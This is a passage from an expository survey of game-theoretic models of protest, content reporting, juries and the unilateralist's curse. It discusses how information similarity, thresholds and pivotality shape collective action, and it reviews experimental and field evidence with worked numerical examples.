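Higher turnout on average does not guarantee that a protest is more likely to succeed. When information becomes more similar, it becomes likelier both that the two groups turn out together and that neither does. If the probability that both turn out rises by a, the probability that exactly one does falls by 2a. For a given strategy, the probability of success in the good state therefore changes by

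a × (chance of success with both groups − 2 × chance of success with one).

With Poisson groups and a fixed n, this is never negative under encouragement, so the highest equilibrium probability of success rises or stays the same. The working paper also concludes that this probability falls or stays the same under discouragement and a version of condition M, but that conclusion is inconsistent with the formula near the boundary. In the example with 24 people needed, the chance of success is 0.21 with one group and almost 1 with both. If the cost is 0.026 instead of 0.03, the equilibrium survives the change in information, and the probability of success in the good state rises from 0.26 to 0.31. For groups with a mean size of 20, greater similarity lowers the chance of success under an unchanged strategy only if 20 or fewer people are enough to bring down the regime. If 21 to 29 people are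 needed, greater similarity weakens the incentive to participate but makes success more likely wherever the equilibrium survives.

The article applies its theorems to censorship. A government may be unable to stop people from learning about an unpopular policy, but by restricting the press it can make them less sure that others know about it too. This makes people's information less similar, which lowers the highest turnout against a strong regime but may raise turnout against a weak one, because people can no longer count on others to protest.

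This prediction depends on several assumptions. It concerns the equilibrium with the highest turnout, but there is always an equilibrium in which nobody protests. It also holds each person's own knowledge of the state fixed, although censorship usually reduces that knowledge too. Even under encouragement, information that is both more similar and more accurate can lower turnout unless beliefs in the good state also spread out in a suitable way. The benefits of success must also be mostly public. If only participants benefit, nobody can free-ride, and more similar information in a state where change is desirable never lowers the highest turnout. More similar information can still lower turnout if participants receive a small reward on top of the public benefit.

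The regime's threshold may also depend on information. Suppose a policymaker uses turnout to judge whether the state is good, and gives way if she is confident enough. When citizens' signals are more similar in the good state, she may want to give way to a smaller crowd. A lower threshold makes it easier for a few people to make a difference, but also more tempting to leave the protest to others. Turnout can then become either more or less informative.

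### Cutoffs in other models of protest

Other papers on protest mostly look for cutoff equilibria and examine how changes in payoffs or the threshold move the cutoff. Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2011), in *Collective Action with Uncertain Payoffs*, study citizens who are uncertain how much better a new regime would be and have only private information about it. They find conditions under which a citizen who is too willing to revolt reduces others' incentives to revolt. With common values, this happens because his participation reveals less about the state if he would revolt on almost any signal. They also show that less accurate information about the value of a revolution can make a revolt more likely, and that public signals from other citizens can make one less likely.

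Shadmehr's *Protest Puzzles* solves a related common-value model with a very large population. A successful revolution is worth θ to everyone and an additional rθ to those who took part, and it succeeds only if a share q of the population takes part. If the prior is uniform, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and q is ½, citizens revolt when their signals exceed 2c/r − 0.80σ. If each citizen's payoff depended on her own signal instead of θ, the cutoff would be 2c/r. Common values lower the cutoff here because citizens receive the extra reward only if the revolution succeeds, which is more likely when θ is high.

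In that version, no individual is pivotal, and citizens participate for the extra reward. If citizens participate only because they might be pivotal, a large population with normally distributed noise has no equilibrium with a finite cutoff. A citizen with a very high signal is almost certain that far more people than necessary will turn out, so she stays home. The best reply to a cutoff strategy is therefore not a cutoff strategy, as with heavy congestion in the two-player example.

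Shadmehr's main model avoids this by making the costs of protest private and the benefit known. There are N + 1 citizens, and a revolution succeeds if more than qN of them take part. Each citizen's cost is a common component plus her own noise, and everyone receives u(N) if the revolution succeeds. With a uniform prior, a citizen whose cost is exactly at the cutoff thinks every share of participants equally likely, as in the investment game. Every number of other participants from 0 to N is then equally likely too, so she is pivotal with probability 1/(N + 1), and the cutoff is

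c* = u(N)/(N + 1).

Gordon Tullock posed a paradox in 1971 by arguing that revolutions should not happen in large societies, because one person has almost no effect on the outcome. Shadmehr's answer is that if each citizen also values a fraction b of every other citizen's gain, u(N) grows in proportion to N, and the cutoff approaches b instead of zero.

The cutoff equilibrium exists only if there is enough noise. Let u(N) = N and q = 0.75, so that the cutoff is close to 1. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.25, a citizen with a cost of 0.3 expects so many others to have low costs that participating is worth only about 0.13 to her. This is less than her cost, so she stays at home, although citizens with higher costs protest. If the standard deviation is 0.4, participating is worth about 0.70 to her, and the cutoff equilibrium exists.

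Near the equilibrium, citizens' choices are substitutes if the threshold q is low and complements if it is high. With symmetric, single-peaked noise, the boundary is ½. In Basak and colleagues' Poisson model, it is about 72% of the expected population. The figures differ because Shadmehr considers a small change in everyone's cutoff, while Basak and colleagues compare participation by one whole group with participation by two. *Protests as strategic games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in Hong Kong in which people who learned that more of their peers planned to protest became less likely to protest themselves. This is consistent with substitution at modest thresholds.

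With a uniform prior, c* does not depend on q, so a tougher regime is safer. With a more informative prior, a tougher regime may be less safe. For example, suppose the common component of costs has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.6, and u(N) = N. In a very large population, raising the required share from 60% to 80% raises the cutoff from 1.15 to 1.65, because citizens near the cutoff think they are more likely to be pivotal. The probability that the regime falls rises from 84% to 87%. Shadmehr calls this the strength of weak states, since people may not bother to overthrow a government that others could easily overthrow without them.

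Dziuda, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2021), in *The Difficulty of Easy Projects*, find the same effect for public projects that need a minimum number of contributors. For standard distributions of costs, a valuable project is more likely to succeed if it needs more contributors. For example, suppose two people have independent costs drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and success is worth 10 to each. If the project needs one contributor, each person contributes when her cost is below 1.75, and the project succeeds 97% of the time. If it needs both, it has two equilibria. In one, each contributes when her cost is below almost 10, and the project succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. In the other, neither contributes. Projects that need fewer contributors are more likely to succeed only when the cost distribution has a fatter right tail than the Cauchy distribution. A government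 grant that reduces the number of contributors needed can therefore make a valuable project less likely to succeed.

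## Tests of information similarity: content reporting and protests

Basak and colleagues predict that more similar information lowers participation when a goal needs few people and raises it when a goal needs many. Manshu Khanna and Bozhang Xia tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Algorithm-Driven Information Similarity and Collective Action* (2026). More similar information lowered participation by 17 percentage points when the goal needed few people and raised it by 34 points when the goal needed many. Evidence from real protests is harder to interpret. A study of Hong Kong students and a study of Russian cities seem to conflict, but neither varied only the similarity of information.

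### The reporting game

Participants in the experiment act as users of an online platform. In each round, a computer groups them and shows each member an algorithmic signal of whether a piece of content is likely to be harmful. Each member then decides whether to report it. Reporting has a cost for the person who does it. If the number of reports reaches a threshold, the platform removes the content. Removing harmful content benefits the whole group, including members who did not report it, so members are tempted to free-ride, as they are in a protest.

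Khanna and Xia (2026) registered the design under the same title at the end of May, six days after the listed start date. They planned 12 sessions with 576 participants, who would each make up to 20 decisions, for a maximum of 11,520. Each session uses low, medium or high thresholds, with four sessions and 192 participants for each level. The similarity of the signals varies between rounds within a session. When similarity is high, group members are more likely to receive the same signal than when it is low, rather than signals the computer generates independently.

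The accuracy of each member's own signal is the same in every round, so a participant who sees a warning should always be equally confident that the content is harmful. The cost of a report does not depend on similarity either. Only her expectations about the other members' signals and reports should change. The design therefore isolates strategic uncertainty by changing the joint distribution of the signals while holding the marginals fixed.

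A hypothetical group of five shows why the threshold matters. Suppose harmful content triggers a warning for each member with probability 0.7, harmless content never does, and members who see a warning report the content 70% of the time. A member with a warning is pivotal if the others' reports fall exactly one short of the threshold. If signals are independent, each other member reports with probability 0.49. If signals are identical, the others have all seen the warning too, so each reports with probability 0.7.

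| Reports needed | Chance of being pivotal, independent signals | Chance of being pivotal, identical signals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Identical signals weaken the incentive to report when two or three reports are enough and strengthen it when four or five are needed. Basak and colleagues prove a related result for committees of more than two members, in which members lose something by voting for an unpopular measure. More diverse information strengthens members' incentive to vote for a measure they believe is justified when few votes are needed to pass it, and weakens that incentive when many are needed.

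Khanna and Xia registered the same predictions for reporting, and included the medium threshold to study the transition between the two cases. The observed effects of −17 and +34 points have the predicted signs. Differences between people cannot easily explain these effects, because the same people made decisions at different levels of similarity. A general wish to please the experimenters cannot easily explain them either, because it would have had to push people in opposite directions under the two thresholds. The comparison between thresholds is less reliable because it depends on only a few sessions of each kind.

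### Beliefs about being pivotal

Before deciding, participants also stated their beliefs about how the others would behave, and earned money for accuracy. *Algorithm-Driven Information Similarity and Collective Action* uses these beliefs to attribute the reversal to perceived pivotality, which is how likely people thought their own report was to decide the outcome. This supports the mechanism in the theory, but participants overestimated their chance of being pivotal under every threshold. When information became more similar, their beliefs about this chance moved in line with the actual chance only at intermediate thresholds.

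Khanna and Xia use "unrecognized pivotality" for the error at easy thresholds and "illusory pivotality" for the error when removal required a nearly unanimous group. Both errors came with welfare losses. Greater participation led to more successful removals and higher welfare only at intermediate thresholds, where beliefs about pivotality moved with actual pivotality.

Such errors might do harm in the group of five. Let removal of harmful content be worth 1 to each member, and let the burden of making a report be 0.5. Suppose first that two reports are enough for removal. When signals become identical, each member has reason to think the others will report. If members therefore report only 40% of warnings, a member with a warning is pivotal with probability 0.35, up from 0.26 with independent signals. Anyone who fails to notice this has no reason to report more often. The chance that harmful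 content is removed falls from 80% to 46%, partly because identical signals all fail together. The group's total benefit falls by about 1.7, while its total reporting burden falls by only about 0.5.

Suppose that all five reports are necessary, and that each member believes the others report 90% of the warnings they see. With independent signals, she puts her chance of being pivotal at 0.16, so a report isn't worth its cost. With identical signals, she puts it at 0.66, so she reports. If members in fact report only 70% of warnings, her true chance is 0.24. The group then spends an average of 1.22 on reports for each piece of harmful content but removes it only 12% of the time, which is worth 0.59 in total. The increased participation leaves the group worse off than if nobody had reported anything.

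In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about one another's strategies, so they cannot systematically misjudge their chance of being pivotal. The experiment's participants therefore did not play the equilibrium that the theory describes, although similarity moved participation in the predicted direction. Szkup and Trevino's participants also misjudged one another. Khanna and Xia asked for beliefs before each decision, which may have made people think harder about the others.

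### Students in Hong Kong

Researchers cannot hold a citizen's own information fixed as precisely outside the laboratory as inside it. Cantoni and colleagues instead changed what students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology believed about each other's plans for the march of 1 July 2016, one of a series of yearly protests against the rule of the Chinese Communist Party.

A week before the march, the researchers emailed the university's undergraduates and asked whether they planned to go and how many other participants in the study they thought would plan to go. About 17% answered yes or "more likely than not" to the first question. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. The final sample had 1,234 students, 833 of whom received the information.

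Cantoni and colleagues split the sample by students' first guesses about turnout, because the true figure raised some students' expectations and lowered others', and an average over everyone could have hidden two opposite effects. The 873 students who first guessed below 17% had guessed about 8% on average. Learning the true figure made them expect a higher turnout and made them significantly less likely to march. The other 361 had guessed about 36% on average. Learning the true figure lowered their expectations and made them significantly more likely to march. Both groups treated others' participation as a substitute for their own.

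Some common objections would predict the opposite result, since news of a large turnout should have raised students' participation if it had convinced them that the cause was good or that the researchers approved of marching. Self-reports are another possible weakness, but the students seem to have been fairly candid. On three of four sensitive political attitudes, including support for Hong Kong's independence, their direct answers did not differ significantly from estimates by a method that concealed individual answers. They understated the fourth, support for violence, by about 17 percentage points.

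A greater limitation is that only 3% of the sample marched, or about 37 students, although 17% of those surveyed had planned to. The effect on turnout therefore depends on the decisions of a few dozen students. The belief questions also paid a bonus for a guess within two percentage points of the truth, which rewards a student for naming the turnout she thinks most likely. Her guess doesn't measure her chance of being pivotal, which depends on how likely she thinks one particular turnout is.

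### A social network in Russia

In Russia, the social network VKontakte made it easier for people to communicate and increased protest. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, studied the demonstrations that followed fraud in the December 2011 parliamentary elections, comparing cities where the network had more users with cities where it had fewer. Of the 625 cities in their sample, 133 had at least one demonstration on the first weekend after the vote.

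Comparing cities by their number of VK users could mislead, since cities with many users might differ in other ways that also encourage protest. The researchers instead used differences in VK use that arose partly by chance from the network's early history. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and at first he approved each account personally. Many early users were his fellow students, and their friends and relatives at home then joined too. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's five-year cohort therefore had more VK users in 2011. The number sent several years earlier or later had no such effect, and the researchers controlled for it.

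Using only the differences in VK use that arose in this way, they estimated that 10% more users in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK use in 2011 did not predict where protests took place in 1987–1992, 1997–2002 or 2005, before the network existed, which suggests that the cities with more users were not simply more prone to protest. In a 2023 corrigendum, the researchers corrected an error in two control variables, so the exact figures from 2020 need some caution.

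Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK mainly made collective action easier. As evidence, they find that its effect on protest was larger in bigger cities and appeared only once VK use passed a critical level. VK did not seem to work by turning people against the government. Cities with more users gave more votes to the government's side, and in a survey a few weeks before the elections, people there were less likely to say that they were ready to protest.

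Their result on rival networks comes closest to a test of similarity. They measured how divided a city's users were between VK and Facebook as the probability that two randomly chosen users belonged to different networks. If nobody used both, this would be 0.5 in an evenly divided city and 0.18 in a city where 90% of users were on one network. For a given total number of users, more divided cities had less protest, although the effect was significant only in larger cities. People discussed the fraud widely on both networks, so the division probably affected whom users could reach more than what they knew about the election. Users of the same network could expect others to have seen the same posts, but they could also more easily arrange a time and place to meet.

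### Can the threshold reconcile the two studies?

Basak and colleagues present the Russian and Hong Kong results as examples of the two forces in their theory, and suggest that the threshold may explain such mixed evidence. If so, the Russian government would be the resilient regime, and the Hong Kong march would have had an easier goal.

The evidence that Hong Kong's threshold was low is weak. The government withdrew an unpopular security bill after about 500,000 people marched in 2003, and a new school curriculum after a march of up to 400,000 in 2012. Before the 2016 march, the students expected a turnout of about 155,000 on average. If they thought a concession needed a crowd as large as the earlier ones, the theory would predict that news of a higher turnout would encourage them. The threshold can explain their behaviour only if they believed a much smaller crowd would be enough. The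 aims of the 2016 march were to denounce the city's chief executive and to mobilize support for democratic parties before an election, and it is unclear whether either aim had a threshold.

The effects also seem too large for pivotality alone to explain. For a student who had guessed 8%, learning that the true figure was 17% meant about 160 more marchers among the people surveyed. That would hardly change anyone's chance of being decisive in a crowd of 155,000, unless she treated her classmates as a guide to the whole city. The Russian election was national, so extra protesters in one provincial city could have had only a small effect on whether the protests as a whole reached a threshold. People may have cared about local turnout for other reasons, such as safety or the company of friends.

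Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for substitution in Hong Kong, and only one of them depends on free-riding:

- A successful march benefits everyone. More public-spirited students were more likely to go, even after taking their political views into account.
- Students thought a larger march was more likely to succeed, but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. If the second effect is stronger, a large expected turnout keeps people away.
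- Marching in a small crowd may be a clearer sign of commitment. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had thought had friends with more extreme views than other marchers did.

Cantoni and colleagues expect substitution mostly in long-running movements under governments that allow some protest, and complementarity in one-off confrontations that will end either the regime or the movement. This explanation also fits both studies, but it depends on the type of conflict instead of the number of people needed. In a continuing movement, each march can also affect the next, which a model of a single protest leaves out. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend one march. Students who attended because of it were more likely to protest a year later, although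 their political beliefs had not changed.

A simpler explanation is that the two studies measured different things. The Hong Kong experiment was designed to change only beliefs about turnout. On VK, people could also learn where to meet, come under pressure from friends and get news about the government. Easier organization could raise turnout even if each person would rather leave the protest to others, as Enikolopov and colleagues point out. Both results can therefore be correct whatever the thresholds were. To test the threshold explanation in the field, researchers would need to compare protests with easy and difficult goals, and vary how much people's sources overlapped while holding constant how much they knew and how easily they could organize.

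## When one participant is enough: the unilateralist's curse

Some acts, unlike a protest, need only one person. One scientist can publish a dangerous discovery even if all her colleagues would have kept it secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups whose members all want the same thing and can each take an action that is good or bad for everyone. If each member follows her own judgment, bad actions happen too often, and the problem gets worse as the group grows. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

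One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but Austin was the one who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How the curse arises

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, an act has a true value V, which may be negative. Each of N people estimates V with an independent error and acts if her estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one person mistakenly carries out a bad act with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of the N does so with probability

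1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors are standard normal. The act then happens 16% of the time with one person, 50% with four and 58% with five. Larger groups are less likely to miss a good act, because a group misses one only if every member underestimates its value enough to reject it.

The curse arises because the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and that estimate tends to be further above the truth in a larger group, even though the average of many estimates would be close to the truth. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting. The winner's curse in auctions has the same source. The curse is milder if others can undo the act, though they may waste resources doing so.

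The same problem arises in reverse when any one member can block a group's action. A permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that the other four permanent members support, so if each follows its own judgment, good resolutions fail too often.

### The equilibrium cutoff

These results assume that people take their own estimates at face value. But a player is pivotal only if everyone else stays out, which is evidence against acting, so she should require a higher signal than she would if she were the only player.

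Take the two-state normal model again. The act is worth +1 to everyone in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and the n players' signals are independent given the state. If the others use the cutoff k, each of them stays out with probability Φ(k−1) in the good state and Φ(k+1) in the bad one. A player with signal s should therefore act if

e^(2s) · [Φ(k−1)/Φ(k+1)]^(n−1) ≥ 1.

The first factor is the odds that the state is good, given her own signal. The second is the adjustment for everyone else staying out. Since the left-hand side rises with s, her best reply is a cutoff. In a symmetric equilibrium she is indifferent at the cutoff c that the others use, so

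e^(2c) · [Φ(c−1)/Φ(c+1)]^(n−1) = 1.

Both factors rise with c, so there is only one solution. With five players, it is c = 1.14. A player who considered only her own signal of 1.14 would put the odds at almost 10 to 1 in favour of the act. But each other player who stays out multiplies those odds by 0.565, so four of them bring the odds down to even.

| Players | Equilibrium cutoff | Bad act happens, cutoff 0 | Bad act happens, equilibrium | Good act happens, equilibrium |
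|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 90% |
| 5 | 1.14 | 58% | 8% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% | 5% | 97% |
| 50 | 2.33 | over 99% | 2% | 99% |

In this model, a larger group makes fewer mistakes of both kinds in equilibrium, even though its members never communicate. Each player in a larger group uses a higher cutoff and so is less likely to act, but more players might have a very strong signal.

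The equilibrium is harder to reach by reasoning about the other players than the formula suggests. If the other four use a cutoff of 0, their inaction is such strong evidence against acting that the best reply is a cutoff of 3.34. But if they all use 3.34, they almost never act, so their inaction is weak evidence and the best reply is a cutoff of 0.02. Repeated best replies keep alternating between very high cutoffs and cutoffs near 0, whereas in the games of complements they moved steadily towards an equilibrium.

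The equilibrium cutoff is also the best one for everyone in the group to use. All the players have the same payoff, so if one of them could gain by changing her cutoff slightly, the group would gain if everyone made the same small change. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best shared cutoff directly, in a model where the act's value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. It is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, the same as in the two-state model.

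### Signals with only two values

A player with a normally distributed signal can require stronger evidence before she acts, but a player whose signal is only "good" or "bad" can't. There may then be no symmetric equilibrium in which each player's signal alone determines whether she acts. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the article, that members of a group may do best in this case to act on a good signal only some of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, derives the probability with which they should act on it.

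Suppose that the two states are equally likely, the stakes are even, and each signal is correct with probability p. If everyone acts on a good signal, a player with a good signal who is pivotal knows that all n − 1 others had bad ones. With three or more players, the bad signals outnumber or outweigh her own, so she should stay out. If nobody ever acts, however, the others' silence tells her nothing, and she should act. In equilibrium, each player must therefore act on a good signal with a probability x that leaves her indifferent:

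(p/(1−p)) · [(1−px)/(1−(1−p)x)]^(n−1) = 1.

With 15 players and 75% accuracy, each player acts on a good signal with probability x of about 15%. The bad act then happens 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acts on every good signal, and the good act happens 82% of the time. Overall, the group does worse than one member deciding alone, who would carry out a bad act 25% of the time and a good one 75% of the time. Every member reasons correctly, but their signals are weak and they don't coordinate.

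Equilibrium does not always require randomizing. With three players and 60% accuracy, the act is good with probability 0.4 when one signal is good and the other two are bad, and with probability 0.23 when all three are bad. If the benefit of a good act is twice the harm of a bad one, players should act whenever the probability that the act is good is above ⅓. Acting on a good signal and staying out on a bad one is then an equilibrium.

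Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, show how the two kinds of model are related. They divide a continuous range of signals into two parts, so that all the signals in each part are equally informative. An equilibrium cutoff can then fall inside one part. Players whose signals are in that part have equally good evidence, but they act or stay out depending on which side of the cutoff their signals fall, with the same result as if they had randomized.

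### Unanimous juries

The two-signal equilibrium comes from research on juries. Under a unanimity rule, any one juror can prevent a conviction, so voting to acquit is a unilateral act. The rule is meant to prevent wrongful convictions, but Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show that it can lead to many of them.

A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. If they follow their signals, their votes are overwhelming evidence of guilt, so she should vote to convict even if her own signal suggests innocence. In equilibrium, jurors with innocent signals therefore sometimes vote to convict, which makes a unanimous vote less reliable.

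An example is a jury of twelve in which each juror's signal is right 75% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If conviction must be unanimous, a juror with an innocent signal votes to acquit only 18% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. The jury convicts 17% of innocent defendants and acquits 43% of guilty ones. If seven votes are enough to convict, it is an equilibrium for jurors to follow their signals, and the error rates fall to 1.4% and 5.4%. Under unanimity, the share of innocent defendants convicted rises from 11% with three jurors towards 19% as the jury grows.

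Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that mistakes disappear in large juries under every rule requiring a fixed fraction of votes except unanimity. Duggan and Martinelli's abstract extends this to continuous signals without qualification, but the exception for unanimity depends on how strong a single signal can be. In the two-signal example, no juror's evidence of innocence is stronger than 3 to 1. With normally distributed signals, a large jury is likely to include someone with much stronger evidence, and mistakes under unanimity also disappear as the jury grows, as in the table above.

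### Pooled and correlated signals

If the players can share their signals before anyone acts, the reason for caution disappears. The odds that the state is good are then e raised to twice the sum of the signals, so the best cutoff returns to 0, but it now applies to the average signal instead of each player's own. With five players, this rule leads the group to act 1.3% of the time when the state is bad and to fail to act 1.3% of the time when it is good.

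When jurors' signals take only two values, one non-binding straw vote is enough to reveal everything they know, as Duggan and Martinelli note, citing Peter Coughlan. It is less clear whether real juries share that much information. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

People must also combine the shared evidence correctly. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, argue that people fail to see that two weak signals of a rare event can together be strong evidence. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1%, and a signal is ten times more likely when the event occurs than when it doesn't. One such signal raises the probability to about 9%, and two independent ones raise it to about 50%. If two members of a group each saw one signal and the group averaged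 their estimates, it would stay at about 9%.

Correlation between signals also lowers the cutoff, but without adding evidence. With two players whose noise terms have correlation ρ, the equilibrium condition becomes

e^(2c) · Φ(r(c−1))/Φ(r(c+1)) = 1, where r = √((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)).

The cutoff falls from 0.54 when the players' noise is independent to 0.39 when its correlation is 0.5 and 0.18 when its correlation is 0.9. A player at the cutoff knows that the other player has probably seen a similar signal, so she learns little from the other's inaction beyond what she already knows from her own signal.

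When the signals are identical, every cutoff at or below 0 is an equilibrium. If the others act on a slightly bad signal, the act will happen anyway, so no player can improve the outcome by staying out. A cutoff above 0 is not an equilibrium, because at any signal between 0 and the cutoff each player would want to act alone. The best equilibrium has a cutoff of 0, and the group then makes the same mistakes as one person deciding alone.

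With five players, replacing independent signals with identical ones therefore reduces the frequency of a bad act from 58% to 16% if everyone ignores the curse and takes her signal at face value. But if the players already allowed for the curse by using the equilibrium cutoff for independent signals, and now use a cutoff of 0, the frequency rises from 8% to 16%. Dietrich and List (2002) study a related limit on majority voting in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. Their jurors all judge the same body of evidence, so adding jurors cannot correct for misleading evidence.

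### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in these situations should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

- **Deliberate together.** People share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may be impossible if they don't know who the others are, or if sharing the information is itself the dangerous act. They may also still disagree after a full discussion.
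- **Adjust one's own estimate.** Each person asks what the act would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. This is the reasoning behind the equilibrium cutoff.
- **Defer in action.** People keep their own opinions but let the group, or one of its members, decide.

Members of a group can defer by following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or letting an arbitrary member, such as the tallest, decide. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

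The table below compares the rules for five players in the two-state model. The last column shows each player's average payoff, which would be 0.5 if the group always knew the state.

| Rule | Bad act happens | Good act happens | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own judgment | 58% | over 99% | 0.21 |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% | 0.34 |
| Equilibrium cutoff | 8% | 95% | 0.43 |
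| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 0.47 |
| Pooled signals | 1% | 99% | 0.49 |

Letting the tallest player decide requires the others to defer. If the tallest does not act, any other player with a signal above 0.83 would expect to do good by acting, and in the good state each of them has such a signal 57% of the time. The equilibrium cutoff doesn't require this deference, because no player wants to depart from it.

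Where a vote is impractical, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people imagine one and act only if they think a majority would agree. They note that this works best for people who realize they are unusually optimistic. It doesn't help in the two-state model, because a player with any signal above 0 thinks most of the group probably has a good signal too, so she acts exactly as she would have without imagining a vote. For the imagined vote to change her decision, she needs some separate knowledge of the others' opinions.

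Deciding who should vote is also difficult. A vote among those able to act leaves out the people whom the act would affect. It may also leave out people who chose not to develop the ability because they thought the act was bad. However, a country that intends to act whatever the result has a weak claim to vote.

### Do people allow for the curse?

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to hypothetical scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. In every case, the people who could impose an event had the same goal but different information.

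Lewis and colleagues found that people often imposed an event that seemed only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. But people also avoided being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes declined to impose an event that seemed desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. Responsibility aversion reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

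One of the games used two boxes, A and B, one of which held a prize for the group. The group opened A unless at least one member imposed B. Each member received a private hint whose strength, between 51% and 100%, was the probability that it was correct, and chose in advance how strong a hint for B had to be before she would impose it. If we treat the strength as continuous, the equilibrium threshold t for n players solves

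(t/(1−t)) · (t/(2−t))^(n−1) = 1.

The equilibrium threshold is 74% for three players and 96% for forty. Baldava fits people's average threshold to the experiment's data in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the game. For a prize of one cent, the fitted average is 76% in a group of three and only 77% in a group of forty. If all forty members used a threshold of 77%, the group would wrongly open B about 89% of the time, compared with 6% in equilibrium.

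Raising the prize to a dollar adds 4.4 percentage points to the fitted threshold, although the stakes do not affect the equilibrium. With the dollar prize, a group of three is more cautious on average than it should be, which fits the finding about responsibility. People seem to respond to the stakes but hardly at all to the size of the group, which matters a great deal. The scenario studies reached professionals who might face such decisions, but what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do for money.

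The results from juries are more favourable to the theory. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites an experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) in which individual jurors responded to the strategic effects of unanimity, although the theory predicted the juries' verdicts less well. The essay mainly argues that the curse applies to people who ignore the information in others' silence, not to rational players. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational people could manage the curse, but doubt that most people can make the calculation, so they turn to norms.

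### What if people have different priors?

Bostrom and colleagues also consider Robert Aumann's result that rational people with the same prior cannot disagree if their posterior beliefs are common knowledge. They give it little practical weight, partly because real people may not share a prior. To draw an inference from being pivotal, a player needs only to believe that the others are more likely to stay out in the bad state than in the good one.

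Suppose that one of the five players thinks the good state is three times as likely as the bad one, while the other four use the cutoff of 1.14. If she were the only player, she would act on any signal above −0.55. Allowing for the others' inaction raises her cutoff to 0.59. This increase of 1.14 is the same as for a player who started with even odds, so how much she should adjust doesn't depend on her prior.

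The others' behavior matters more than her initial belief. If the other four used a cutoff of 3, because they were very pessimistic or afraid of punishment, the adjustment would be only 0.05. She would learn almost nothing about the act from their silence, and could safely rely on her own judgment.

### Does conformity cost too much?

Many valuable changes began with someone who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of the others with access to the papers presumably thought a leak would do harm, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, goes further, arguing that unilateral action has mostly been beneficial, so a norm against it would prevent too much good.

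Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than unsuccessful ones, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also argue that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. Removing the curse would then help only where that deference has weakened, which they think may have happened in science. The 2013 version adds that their principle could strengthen groups that are already too powerful, such as a criminal cartel, which would last longer if its members hesitated to leave.

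The cutoff model partly supports both sides. Ellsberg's colleagues had strong reasons to keep quiet whatever they thought of the war, so their silence was weak evidence against a leak. Too much conformity also does far more harm than the curse when good acts gain much more than bad ones lose. If a good act gains 10 and a bad one still loses 1, five players who each follow their own judgment get an average payoff of 4.51. The equilibrium cutoff of 0.69 raises this only to 4.86, while an overly strict cutoff of 3 reduces it to 0.54.

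Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. A market economy likewise benefits from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most fail. In these cases, the first person to act is not really enough to determine the final outcome.

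Armstrong would apply the extra caution only to rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. His examples include leaded petrol, which its designer introduced in the 1920s when governments had little ability to control pollution, and research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. Ordinary scientific review did not develop to handle a small chance of catastrophe, and researchers are likely to disagree widely about the risk because they have little past data.

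## Voting or abstaining when some voters know more

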